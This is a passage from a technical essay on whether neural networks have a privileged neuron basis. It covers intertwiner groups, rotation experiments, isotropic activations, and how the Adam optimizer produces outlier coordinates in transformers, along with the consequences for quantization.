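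Now take $A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, an example from the same paper, which swaps the coordinates and doubles one of them. It sends the three points to $(0,2)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,2)$. ReLU changes none of these, so $B = A$ works for all three. A point with a negative coordinate is a harder test. Applying $A$ to $(-1,3)$ gives $(3,-2)$, which ReLU turns into $(3,0)$. Applying ReLU first gives $(0,3)$, which $A$ also sends to $(3,0)$. The shear $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ passes on the first three points but fails on $(-1,3)$, where applying the shear first gives $(2,3)$ and applying ReLU first gives $(3,3)$.

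The general result has a short proof. Suppose $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, its graph is not a straight line, and it has a derivative except at finitely many points. The $i$-th coordinate of the defining equation is

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_k a_{ik}x_k\Big) = \sum_k b_{ik}\,\sigma(x_k),$$

and differentiating with respect to $x_j$ gives

$$a_{ij}\,\sigma'\Big(\sum_k a_{ik}x_k\Big) = b_{ij}\,\sigma'(x_j).$$

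The right side depends only on $x_j$. If row $i$ of $A$ had another non-zero entry besides $a_{ij}$, we could change the left side by varying a different coordinate while the right side stayed the same. So each row of $A$ has exactly one non-zero entry, and since $A$ is invertible, so does each column. In other words, $A$ permutes the coordinates and rescales them. The only remaining question is which scale factors $a$ satisfy $\sigma(ax) = b\,\sigma(x)$ for some $b$, and the answer depends on the nonlinearity:

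| Nonlinearity | Matrices $A$ in the group | Matching $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| identity (a linear layer) | every invertible matrix | $A$ |
| sigmoid, $e^x/(1+e^x)$ | permutations | $A$ |
| GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | permutations | $A$ |
| ReLU and Leaky ReLU | permutations with positive scaling | $A$ |
| $x^d$ (with $d > 1$) | permutations with any non-zero scaling | $A$ with its entries raised to the power $d$ |

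Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. The definition allows only linear maps, so the table omits some symmetries that involve the biases. For example, the sigmoid satisfies $\sigma(-x) = 1 - \sigma(x)$, so we can flip the sign of a neuron's input and adjust the next layer's weights and bias to compensate, which leaves each neuron's axis where it was.

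A theorem in the same paper connects ReLU's group to the neuron basis. The group consists of exactly the invertible matrices that map the set of $n$ rays from the origin along the positive neuron axes to itself. If the whole group preserves some finite set of rays, then every ray in that set lies along a neuron axis, in the positive or negative direction, so the group alone determines where the neuron axes are. For example, stretching the first coordinate by $t$ moves the ray through $(1,1)$ to the ray through $(t,1)$. Each $t$ gives a different ray, so the group cannot preserve a finite set that contains the ray through $(1,1)$.

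This last step needs the scaling, so it fails for the sigmoid and GELU. Under permutations alone, the ray through $(1,1)$ does not move, and the rays through $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ swap places. A smaller group preserves more structures, and the neuron axes are only some of them. To single out the axes in a GELU layer, we also need to know that each output of the nonlinearity depends on only one coordinate. Godfrey and colleagues say the theorem could "potentially" justify studying individual neurons, and they treat that justification as something to test.

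### Recovering the neurons from the function

The intertwiner group gives changes that leave a layer's function unchanged. There might be other such changes that are not linear maps of the hidden layer. Three theorems limit this possibility, each for a particular kind of network.

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that the function computed by a tanh network with one hidden layer determines its hidden neurons, except for their order and signs. This holds if no neuron is redundant, meaning that every neuron affects the output, none is constant, and no two compute the same thing up to sign. Charles Fefferman proved a similar result in 1994 for tanh networks with any number of layers. His result requires that no weight or bias is zero, that the biases within a layer differ in absolute value, and that certain ratios of weights are not simple fractions. Weights and biases drawn at random from a continuous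 distribution almost surely meet these conditions.

David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed in 2020 how to recover the neurons of a ReLU network, up to order and positive scaling, by querying the network. The graph of the network's function consists of flat pieces, with a crease wherever a neuron switches on or off. The crease of a first-layer neuron is straight, while the crease of a deeper neuron bends where it crosses the crease of an earlier one. The method uses these bends to work out each neuron's layer, so it works only if the creases are visible in the function and cross in enough places.

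Without such conditions the claim about ReLU is false. Since $\text{ReLU}(t) - \text{ReLU}(-t) = t$, the following holds for all numbers $u$ and $v$:

$$\text{ReLU}(u) + \text{ReLU}(v) + \text{ReLU}(-u-v) = \text{ReLU}(-u) + \text{ReLU}(-v) + \text{ReLU}(u+v).$$

One network with three hidden neurons can compute the left side, and another can compute the right. The first has a neuron that is on exactly when $u$ is positive, and the second has one that is on exactly when $u$ is negative. The networks agree on every input, but permuting the hidden neurons and scaling them by positive factors cannot turn one into the other.

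Even so, the function computed by a typical tanh network determines its hidden coordinates up to order and sign, whereas a linear network's function leaves them almost entirely undetermined. The tanh network's neurons are therefore more than an arbitrary choice of coordinates. But the theorems apply only to networks that use the same kind of nonlinearity and produce exactly the same outputs on every input. Two trained networks that only agree closely on a test set don't meet the second condition and may have quite different neurons.

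### Maps that depend on the input

The intertwiner group contains only fixed matrices. In *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (2022), Bo Zhao and colleagues showed that every invertible matrix can act on a nonlinear layer without changing its output if the compensating matrix may vary with the input. An invertible matrix can map any non-zero vector to any other, so after transforming the first layer by $A$, some matrix maps $\sigma(Az)$ back to $\sigma(z)$ for a given input, provided neither is zero. Allowing input-dependent matrices would therefore seem to make the whole linear group a symmetry, and the neuron basis would no longer be privileged.

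The 45-degree rotation shows the cost of this. After the rotation and ReLU, the points $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ have become $(0,\ 0.71)$ and $(0,\ 1.41)$, which lie on one ray. A matrix sends points on one ray to points on one ray, but $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ are on different rays. We can restore either point with a suitable matrix, but no matrix restores both. With ReLU some points are beyond repair altogether. The point $(-2,1)$ rotates to $(-2.12,\ -0.71)$, which ReLU sends to zero, and no matrix can get $(0,1)$ back from that. (The construction needs a nonlinearity that never produces the zero vector from a non-zero one, such as the sigmoid.)

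A network uses the same weights for all its inputs. Weights that change with each input would define a separate network for each one, which is not a symmetry in the strict sense used here. Whether a basis is privileged does, however, depend on how many inputs we consider. If there are no more inputs than neurons, and the transformed activation vectors are linearly independent, then one fixed matrix can restore all the original activations. On a data set that small, calling the neuron basis special would be as meaningless as it is for a linear network. Image classifiers normally train on far more images than they have channels in any layer, so this exception does not apply to them.

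The later layers of a deep network are nonlinear and transform different inputs differently, so together they could perhaps still learn to undo a rotation that no single matrix can undo. The algebra doesn't settle this, but researchers have tested it.

### Rotating a trained layer

Godfrey and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network to about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They multiplied the weights and biases of one layer by a matrix $A$, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data). They call the resulting loss of accuracy the rotation penalty. When $A$ was a random permutation with random positive scaling, the penalty was small, as the theory predicts, because the next matrix only has to learn the inverse of $A$. When $A$ was a random rotation, the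 penalty was much larger. A permutation with scaling also scrambles the numbers that the next layer receives, so scrambling alone does not explain the larger penalty.

In a harsher version of their experiment that rotated and froze a layer, Brown and colleagues rotated the first layer, froze it and retrained the rest, then did the same to each later layer in turn. Errors increased with depth and were about as large as if the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Rotating the early layers did less harm, but earlier work had found that early layers of vision networks can be random without hurting performance much.

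The later layers do not learn to undo the rotation, even with plenty of data and several nonlinear layers. This is good evidence that a trained layer's features depend on how they line up with the neurons, but not that the network needed any particular features to be on the axes. If we inserted the rotation before training and left the earlier weights free, they could learn to cancel it, and the network would learn its features in the new position. The two studies share an author and use the same small architecture, so they are not fully independent confirmations.

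### Interpretability under rotation

Godfrey and colleagues also tested whether people can understand the neurons, using network dissection, a method that David Bau and others introduced in 2017. The method uses images in which annotators have labelled each pixel with concepts such as colours, textures, objects and scenes. A channel of a convolutional network applies the same neuron at every position of an image. For each channel, the method marks the places where the activation is in the top 0.5% of that channel's values and compares the marked area with the area that carries each label. If the intersection of the two areas is more than 0.04 of their union, the channel counts as a detector for that concept. This standard is generous, since a channel could pass even if most of the places it marked were wrong.

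Bau and colleagues had found that the number of detectors in one layer of an image classifier fell as they rotated the activations away from the neuron axes. If the nonlinearity is responsible, the fall should disappear in a layer without one. Godfrey and colleagues compared three networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. The first was a standard ResNet-50, an image classifier whose blocks each add their output to a running sum and then apply a ReLU. The second, which reached 76.1% accuracy, was a ResNet-50 they trained without that final ReLU. The third was ConvNeXt, a more recent design that also has no nonlinearity at that point. They applied random rotations gradually, from no rotation to a full one.

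The share of interpretable units fell with rotation in the standard ResNet-50 but stayed level in the modified ResNet-50, which lacks the final ReLU. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the ReLU itself makes neurons easier to interpret than mixtures of neurons, because the two networks differ in little else. One weakness is that the networks without the final ReLU had far fewer units that matched any concept before rotation, so the share had less room to fall.

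The results for ConvNeXt are harder to explain. The share of interpretable units rose with rotation there, as it did in a convolutional layer inside a block of the modified ResNet-50. If nothing in a layer distinguished the neuron basis from its rotations, rotating it should make no systematic difference. The rise suggests that something does distinguish it and makes individual neurons less interpretable than the average direction. In ConvNeXt this could be the convolutions that process each channel separately, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

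### Moving and removing the favoured directions

To find out what made the features line up with the axes, we can change the nonlinearity before training and see whether their alignment changes. Rotating a network after training shows only what the trained network depends on.

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird changed which directions the nonlinearity favoured in small autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. In a representative network, this layer had 24 neurons, and the later tanh functions acted along 48 directions Bird chose instead of along the neuron axes. Before training, the activation vectors for images of handwritten digits were not concentrated in any direction. After training, they clustered around the chosen directions and not around the neuron axes. The clustering was uneven across planes, with about 90% of the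 data near a favoured direction at the peak in some and almost none in many others.

Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, then removed the favoured directions. The comparison is between ordinary tanh, which acts on each coordinate, and a version that acts only on a vector's length:

$$f_{\text{elementwise}}(x) = (\tanh x_1, \dots, \tanh x_n), \qquad f_{\text{isotropic}}(x) = \tanh(|x|)\,\frac{x}{|x|}.$$

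The two functions agree exactly on the neuron axes and differ elsewhere. Elementwise tanh sends the point $(2,1)$ to about $(0.96,\ 0.76)$. It compresses the larger coordinate more, which turns the vector from 27 degrees above the horizontal axis to 38 degrees, towards the diagonal. The isotropic version sends $(2,1)$ to about $(0.87,\ 0.44)$, which still lies at 27 degrees. Rotating a vector before applying the isotropic version has the same effect as rotating it afterwards, so every rotation is in its intertwiner group. The intertwiner group of elementwise tanh contains only permutations with sign flips.

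Bird trained five autoencoders with each function on CIFAR images and measured a layer of 18 neurons. Bird chose reconstruction as the task because a classifier's output has one coordinate for each label, which would itself favour a basis. The layer had no activation function before it, so tanh could not produce clusters by confining the layer's values to a box. Any effect of tanh on this layer must therefore have come through training, as the error signal from later layers shaped the earlier weights.

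For each pair of neuron axes, Bird selected the activation vectors within about 41 degrees of the axes' plane, projected them onto it, and combined all the planes into one picture. With elementwise tanh, the vectors gathered during training into narrow beams, mostly along the axes or the diagonals between them, while with the isotropic version they formed a roughly round cloud. By the end of training, the picture contained about 200,000 points for the elementwise networks and about 2,000 for the isotropic ones.

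These numbers don't support Bird's conclusion that a great majority of the representations had aligned. Bird counts 60,000 images in the training set, so the larger total must count some images more than once. Eighteen neurons give 153 planes, and a vector on an axis lies in 17 of them. About 12,000 such vectors, a fifth of the data, would be enough to produce 200,000 points. But 2,000 points can come from at most 2,000 vectors, so the difference between the two kinds of network is still large.

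Bird repeated the comparison with Leaky ReLU, which, unlike tanh, has no upper or lower limit and a slope that never approaches zero. The elementwise function again produced beams, while an isotropic counterpart produced mostly smooth clouds. In the first layer, however, the beams nearly always ran in two opposite directions along a single diagonal, and seldom along the axes. Bird attributes this to symmetry, since permuting the coordinates leaves the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$ unchanged, whereas the sign flips allowed by tanh would change it. As a check, Bird built two versions of Leaky ReLU that do allow sign flips, and many of their beams lay along the axes, as with tanh.

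This check is clever, but it does not fit well with the theorem about ReLU. Leaky ReLU's intertwiner group also contains positive scalings, which move the diagonal. Under the whole group, only the neuron axes are special, yet the activation vectors mostly lay elsewhere. This is probably because scaling preserves the function but not the path of training, which depends on the size of the initial weights and of the training steps. So we may be able to learn from a function's symmetries which directions the computation distinguishes, but not where training will put the activations.

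The evidence has other limits. Bird judged the pictures by eye, without a statistical test for alignment. The method also produces some structure by itself: random points from a perfectly round distribution gave faint clusters along the axes, and pixel values between 0 and 1 gave stronger ones along the diagonals. When Bird repeated the experiments with normalised data, the two kinds of function still differed, though the beams were more diffuse. In several cases the picture for an elementwise network was almost empty. Bird takes this as a sign that the vectors had gathered along a diagonal far from every plane. That may be right, but it means that beams at any angle, or no beams at all, can count in favour of the theory. Some of the deeper isotropic networks also formed clusters, usually away from the axes.

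The networks had a few dozen neurons per layer and at most a few hidden layers, and both studies have a single author. The studies don't show how strong the effect is in a large model that also has normalisation layers and a different optimizer. At this scale, they establish fairly well that the nonlinearity's favoured directions cause the clusters, because the clusters moved when those directions moved, and most of the clusters disappeared when those directions did.

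### Is the structure an artefact?

Bird draws a stronger conclusion, that the clustering is an artefact of the choice of function. On this view, neurons with recognisable meanings and features with discrete directions result from applying a function to one coordinate at a time, rather than from something deep about how networks learn, and a different choice would remove them. Bird adds that the clustering seems to do harm, since networks with clusters reconstructed images with measurably more error, but calls this result preliminary. Even a reliable difference in error would be hard to interpret, because the functions differ in more than their symmetry. Elementwise tanh sends $(2,1)$ to a vector of length 1.23, while the isotropic version never produces a vector longer than 1.

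The word "artefact" can mean something introduced by the researcher's method of analysis or something that results from a design choice. The faint clusters that Bird's method finds in random data are artefacts in the first sense. The clusters in the elementwise networks are artefacts only in the second sense, because a person chose tanh. They are still a real property of those networks, with a known cause, and someone who had never heard of interpretability could detect them.

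Bird claims that the clusters are an artefact of design, because the activation function produces the same kind of structure whatever the data. This makes it risky to read the structure as information about the world. If tanh draws activation vectors towards the axes in any task, a cluster on an axis is weak evidence that the images contain a corresponding distinct category, since smoothly varying inputs could also end up in separate clusters. A researcher who wants to know what a cluster represents still has to check which inputs are in it. Bird did this for labelled subsets of the data in an earlier study and reported some neurons that each respond to a single recognisable category, so the clusters do sometimes carry meaning.

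### What the neuron basis constrains

An elementwise nonlinearity easily satisfies independence as a constraint on interpretation. Which operation acts on which number is a fact about the network, and it has consequences that don't depend on how anyone describes the network, such as the accuracy lost after a rotation.

ReLU's group contains only a small share of the possible linear changes of coordinates. For a layer of 512 neurons, an arbitrary invertible matrix has 262,144 adjustable entries, while a matrix in ReLU's group has only 512 positive scale factors and a choice of neuron order. This restriction makes the claim about a detector in the small network meaningful again, apart from the exact activation value. Scaling can change the activation of 5 to any positive number, so the number 5 has no significance. But positive scaling never switches a neuron on or off, so the claim that some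 neuron is on for $(1,2)$ and off for $(2,-1)$ is still meaningful and could be false.

We would learn very little from the same claim about a wide layer. Suppose 512 neurons have random weights and no biases, and take any two inputs at right angles. Each neuron has a one in four chance of being on for the first input and off for the second, so at least one almost certainly will be. A structural claim can therefore be trivial even after we fix the basis, if its condition is too weak and the layer has enough neurons. Fixing the basis lets researchers make claims that could turn out false, but they still have to make those claims specific enough, for instance by specifying a neuron's response to thousands of inputs instead of two.

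The neuron basis is more stable in some senses than in others. Within one trained network, the neuron axes stay fixed when we change the test images or the method of analysis, whereas directions estimated by an algorithm may change. Every network of the same design also has neuron axes, but what the neurons respond to matches only imperfectly across separately trained networks.

The case for the neuron basis is weakest on relevance. The rotation experiments show that the computation uses the neuron axes, but it is much less certain that individual features line up with those axes. In the standard ResNet-50, neurons were more interpretable than mixtures of neurons, but most of Bird's Leaky ReLU networks put their activations on a diagonal. A layer may also represent more features than it has neurons, in which case matching each neuron to one feature cannot be right. The nonlinearity determines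 where the network can treat coordinates separately, but training may or may not use those coordinates to keep features apart. The argument also does not cover parts of a network that no elementwise function acts on, such as the residual stream in a transformer.

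## The Adam optimizer and outlier coordinates in transformers

Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in the residual stream of large language models hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. We would expect the coordinates to look much alike, since we can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing what the network computes. *LLM.int8()* (2022) studies models with up to 13 billion parameters and counts a coordinate as an outlier if it reaches a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. In large models, a coordinate is an outlier either in most layers or in none.

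Some features of the text can be expected to be large, but it is strange for one to lie on an axis. A feature with a random direction would be spread over all $d$ coordinates of the residual stream, and each would hold about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size, or 2.8% for $d = 1{,}280$. Something must have distinguished the coordinate axes from other directions. Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause by ruling out candidates, in the same study in which they rotated a trained language model.

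### Kurtosis as a test

Counting values above 6 requires an arbitrary threshold, so they also used kurtosis, a measure of how much a few extreme entries dominate a list of numbers. For an activation vector $x$, it is roughly

$$\text{kurtosis}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2}.$$

(The textbook version subtracts the mean first, which makes little difference here.) Its value depends heavily on how the vector lies relative to the axes:

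| Vector with 1,280 coordinates | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| random direction | about 3 |
| along one axis | 1,280 |
| one coordinate of 20, the rest random with a typical size of 1 | about 74 |
| every coordinate the same size | 1 |

The first value is 3 because the coordinates of a random direction behave like draws from a Gaussian, which has kurtosis 3. The same is true of a sum of features in random directions. In the second row, a vector $(a, 0, \dots, 0)$ has kurtosis $(a^4/1280) / (a^2/1280)^2 = 1280$ for any nonzero $a$.

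If the average kurtosis over many tokens is well above 3, the axes are special, but an average of 3 doesn't show that they aren't. If each axis carried exactly one feature, and the strengths of these features were independent and Gaussian with the same spread, the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage and colleagues consider this case unlikely because they expect most features to be absent from most inputs, which produces heavier tails. The test can also miss structure along diagonals, where Bird found many of the activations in small Leaky ReLU networks. The last row of the table is a vector of that kind, and its kurtosis is below 3.

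### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

The model had 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates exceeded 6 at least once in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. The kurtosis was far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the recorded activations.

Layer normalisation was the first suspect. The standard version subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the diagonal direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, which singles out the axes. The researchers trained a model with a version that does neither:

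$$x_i \;\mapsto\; \alpha\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}.$$

This model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed. The outliers therefore do not depend on the two parts of layer normalisation that treat coordinates differently. But the new version still divides by the length of the vector, so the experiment does not fully rule out normalisation as a cause.

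Rounding was the second possible cause. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small number's precision. Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that networks might do better by keeping features of very different sizes in separate coordinates. If a trained network relied on this separation, rotating it should make its performance noticeably worse, but the rotation barely changed its loss.

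Rounding might still have mattered during training, so the researchers trained two more models with rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer read from the residual stream through the same fixed random rotation and wrote back through its inverse. The stream was stored in one basis, while the weights of all the layers used another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write used its own random rotation, so the layers shared no basis. Both models reached the same loss as the ordinary one, apart from noise.

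| Model | Kurtosis in the stream's stored basis | Kurtosis in the basis the layers compute in |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | far above 3 | the same basis |
| shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | about as heavy-tailed as the ordinary model |
| independent rotations | almost exactly 3 | slightly heavy-tailed, mostly in early layers |

The outliers appeared in the basis of the weights. Rounding in the stream's running sum should have produced them in the basis in which the computer stored that sum. The results in the last row show that one layer alone produces only a small effect, and that large outliers arise only when many layers act along the same axes. They also show that a transformer can learn equally well when its layers share no basis.

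After these eliminations, the optimizer was the most suspicious operation left. Nearly all large language models of the time used Adam, which scales the update to each weight separately. Elhage and colleagues concluded only provisionally that Adam was the cause, because they could not rule out a mechanism nobody had thought of.

### One step of Adam

Gradient descent moves the parameters $\theta$ against the gradient $g$ of the loss, in proportion to a step size $\eta$, so the new parameters are $\theta - \eta g$. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, $m_i$ for the gradient and $v_i$ for its square, and updates

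$$\theta_i \;\leftarrow\; \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. On the first step, after a standard correction for averages that start at zero, $m_i = g_i$ and $v_i = g_i^2$. Each parameter with a non-zero gradient then moves by almost exactly $\eta$, whether its gradient is large or small.

Take the loss $L(a,b) = 10a + b$ with learning rate $\eta = 0.1$. The gradient is $(10, 1)$. If we describe the same two parameters in coordinates rotated by the matrix $O = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$, the gradient becomes $(5.2, 8.6)$.

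| Optimizer | Step in the original coordinates | Step in the rotated coordinates | Rotated step, converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient descent | $(-1,\ -0.1)$ | $(-0.52,\ -0.86)$ | $(-1,\ -0.1)$ |
| Adam | $(-0.1,\ -0.1)$ | $(-0.1,\ -0.1)$ | $(-0.14,\ 0.02)$ |

Gradient descent takes the same step under both descriptions. Adam lowers $b$ under one and raises it under the other, although the loss function and the starting point are the same.

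For gradient descent, the agreement holds for any rotation $R$ because rotating the parameters by $R$ also rotates the gradient by $R$, and $R\theta - \eta Rg = R(\theta - \eta g)$. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) calls an optimizer with this property rotation equivariant and attributes Adam's lack of it to the division by a separate number for each parameter. Adam's steps still transform in the same way as the parameters if $R$ only reorders the coordinates or flips their signs, as Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*.

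Singh also tested whether the effect matters in training, using pairs of small transformers that learned modular addition. An attention head's query and key weights can rotate together without affecting its output, and the models in each pair initially differed only by such rotations. They therefore started out computing the same function, and they saw the same data in the same order. Under Adam, their outputs differed after a single step, by four orders of magnitude more than in a control pair that differed only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, the product of the query and key weights, which is all that affects the head's attention scores, differed by 56%. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a sample of the data, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the controls. So did pairs trained with a variant of Adam that shares one $v$ among all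 parameters. The dependence on coordinates therefore comes from scaling each parameter separately, rather than from adapting the step size.

Singh did not look for outliers in the residual stream, and the algebra alone doesn't predict them. The reorderings and sign flips that map the set of axes to itself also map the set of diagonals to itself, and Adam's first step in the example lies along a diagonal. Adam's update rule explains how the stored axes could come to matter, but the evidence that large values end up on them comes from experiments.

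### Changing the optimizer

The most direct experiment is to train the same model with each optimizer. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on synthetic children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 under Adam. It stayed at about 0 under SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients but is still rotation equivariant. SGD needed roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is only one small model, but both runs used the same design and data, so these were not enough to produce the outliers without Adam. The SGD run was also longer and had fewer outliers, so prolonged training does not explain them.

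Adam is not enough by itself either. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, varied both the optimizer and the design of the transformer's blocks. Their version of kurtosis first averages each coordinate's squared values over many inputs, so it equals 1 when all coordinates have the same typical size and $d$ when one coordinate dominates completely. These are their results for language models with 125 million parameters, averaged over layers:

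| Block design | AdamW (a common form of Adam) | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| standard, with layer normalisation | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| modified, without the usual normalisation | 12.0 | 1.2 |

SOAP runs Adam in rotated coordinates, which it computes from the gradients and updates during training. It therefore scales each rotated coordinate separately, rather than each stored one. If Adam's preference for the stored axes causes the outliers, SOAP should reduce them, and it did. The models trained with SOAP also predicted text slightly better.

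Changing the transformer blocks reduced the outliers even under AdamW. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the standard design reached a kurtosis above 600, while the modified one stayed below 10 and matched its loss. The modified blocks differ in several ways, including that each layer contributes less and queries and keys are normalised separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layer normalisation. He et al. attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between normalisation and per-coordinate scaling. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, which removed only the parts of normalisation that depend on the basis.

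An identity in the same paper suggests how the two causes might divide the work. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $n$ inputs, scaled so that its entries have a mean square of 1. Then

$$n^2 d\;\text{kurtosis}(X) + \sum_{i \neq j} (X^{\top}X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} (XX^{\top})_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

The right side adds up the squared inner products between the states that different inputs produce, which no rotation changes. The sum is large when the states are similar, that is, when they share a large common component. The left side divides the same total between kurtosis and correlations among the coordinates, so a rotation can only move some of it from one to the other. In the extreme case where every input produces the same vector, the kurtosis is $d$ if that vector lies on an axis and 1 if it is spread evenly over the coordinates. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters,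 He and colleagues found that the layer where kurtosis peaked, at over 1,000, was also the one where different inputs produced the most similar states.

An outlier coordinate arises when the residual stream has a large component that many inputs share and this component lies on a stored axis. The component is equally large in every rotated basis, so it can be described without reference to Adam's preference for certain axes, though the optimizer may still affect how large it grows. Only its alignment with an axis needs an explanation that distinguishes the axes from other directions, which Adam's preference provides.

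Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, removed the outliers at a much larger scale. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens using Muon, an optimizer that rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry. Excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models, and the changes added only 2% overhead to training. A large language model can evidently work without outlier coordinates. They also simplified the normalisation to a single scale and added a learned projection to the embeddings, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to Muon. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models optimized with Muon and with Adam and found lower activation kurtosis with Muon on four benchmarks, but the differences were small.

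### Rotating the outliers away

Much of this research is motivated by quantization, which saves memory and time by storing a network's numbers with very few bits. Outliers make quantization less accurate. For example, the vector from the kurtosis table has one coordinate of 20 and 1,279 others of typical size 1. Suppose we store each coordinate as a whole number from $-7$ to 7 times a common scale. To represent 20, the scale must be about 2.9, so coordinates smaller than about 1.4 in size, which include most of the others, round to zero. After a random rotation, the coordinate of 20 contributes only about 0.56 to a typical entry. The largest entry is now around 4, so the scale can be about 0.6, and far fewer coordinates round to zero.

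*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to language models that were already trained. The method rotates the residual stream and several other internal states, which leaves the output unchanged before rounding, and then stores weights and activations in 4 bits. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept 99% of its accuracy on tasks given without examples. According to *DFRot* (2024), QuaRot did better with randomized Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same magnitude, than with ordinary random rotations. Later methods learn the rotation.

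Rotating the stream makes almost no difference at the precision used for training, but these results show that the choice of coordinates matters a great deal when rounding is coarse. In one of the standard models that He and colleagues trained with AdamW, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 16.0 to 63.4 when they stored weights and activations in 8 bits. Adam's basis is a bad one for low-precision computation, and removing the alignment with the axes makes the network more accurate there.

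### What the large values do

Adam could be responsible for where the large values lie even if the values themselves do something useful. These large values include "massive activations", which are huge values at a few token positions, and other outlier coordinates that are large for most inputs.

*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found the first kind of outlier in a fixed set of coordinates, mostly at the start of a text and at tokens with little meaning, such as a full stop. These large values appear in early layers, persist through the middle of the network and fade near the end. They seem to be involved in attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention than their content justifies. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the large values align a token's query and key vectors, which then draws attention to the token.

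Whether the network needs this arrangement is disputed. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. Adding learned biases to the keys and values removed massive activations from small GPT-2 models, which suggests that they made up for a missing part. But attention sinks have been proved necessary for certain computations in which the network must wait for a trigger. One change to the attention formula removed the sinks but left the massive activations, so massive activations can occur without sinks.

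*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that, in the last layer of many language models, coordinates that are large on most inputs raise the scores of common words. This gives the model a sensible default when the context provides little information. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) had already connected outliers to word frequency. It also found outliers in an image model, but not in protein or audio models, and suggested that this was because the protein and audio models have smaller vocabularies. If so, whether outliers form also depends on the data.

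A third proposal, from *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), is that networks use outliers to rescale the rest of the stream through normalisation, and that this is essential for training. One very large coordinate lengthens the vector, so normalisation shrinks all the others. If 1,279 coordinates have a typical size of 1 and one has a value of 100, the others end up about a third as large after normalisation as they would without the outlier. GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, also has persistently large coordinates, even though its design removes attention sinks from the real tokens and it has no massive activations.

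All these roles require a large component in some direction, but that direction doesn't obviously have to be an axis. A vector of length 100 shrinks the others just as much if it points between the axes. The matrix that turns the stream into word scores can favour common words along any direction, and in one model the size of GPT-2, the best direction for this default prediction is a mixture of three coordinates. The independent-rotations model had almost no outlier coordinates and learned as well as the ordinary one, which supports the same conclusion. The evidence that outliers are useful is therefore compatible with the evidence that their alignment with the axes is a side effect.

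### Structure defined by the prediction

In forum posts and a preprint from August 2026, Guda looks for a different kind of privilege, defined by what the model is about to predict. Guda takes the direction that the output matrix assigns to the predicted token, removes it from the residual stream, and sorts the remaining directions by how much the stream varies along them across a set of prompts. On short questions, the leading group contained only about four dimensions, and it was no larger in models with wider streams.

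Guda then scrambled different groups of directions while ten models generated text. Scrambling the leading group changed the first generated word or word fragment for 64% of the prompts. It also changed the kind of response in 42.3% of the outputs, for instance from continuing a story to asking what the user wanted. Scrambling the next group changed the kind of response in only 8.8% of the outputs, and scrambling randomly chosen directions did so in 1.5%.

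This is at least evidence about what the computation uses, which is missing for the outlier axes. But the leading group is by construction where the stream varies most, so scrambling it probably moves the state much further than scrambling a similar number of random directions, which was the control. Guda has also not repeated the analysis with a token the model did not predict, so it is unclear how much the predicted token contributes. The work has a single author, and Guda suggests in one post that trained models fail to keep their function under a compensated rotation, which contradicts what Elhage and colleagues found.

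Even if the results hold up, they don't establish a privileged basis. The output direction and the directions of greatest variation rotate with the stream, so the structure is the same in every rotated copy of the network. This may be an advantage, because a direction we can identify by its effect on the output doesn't depend on how the weights are stored.

### A basis that the computation does not need

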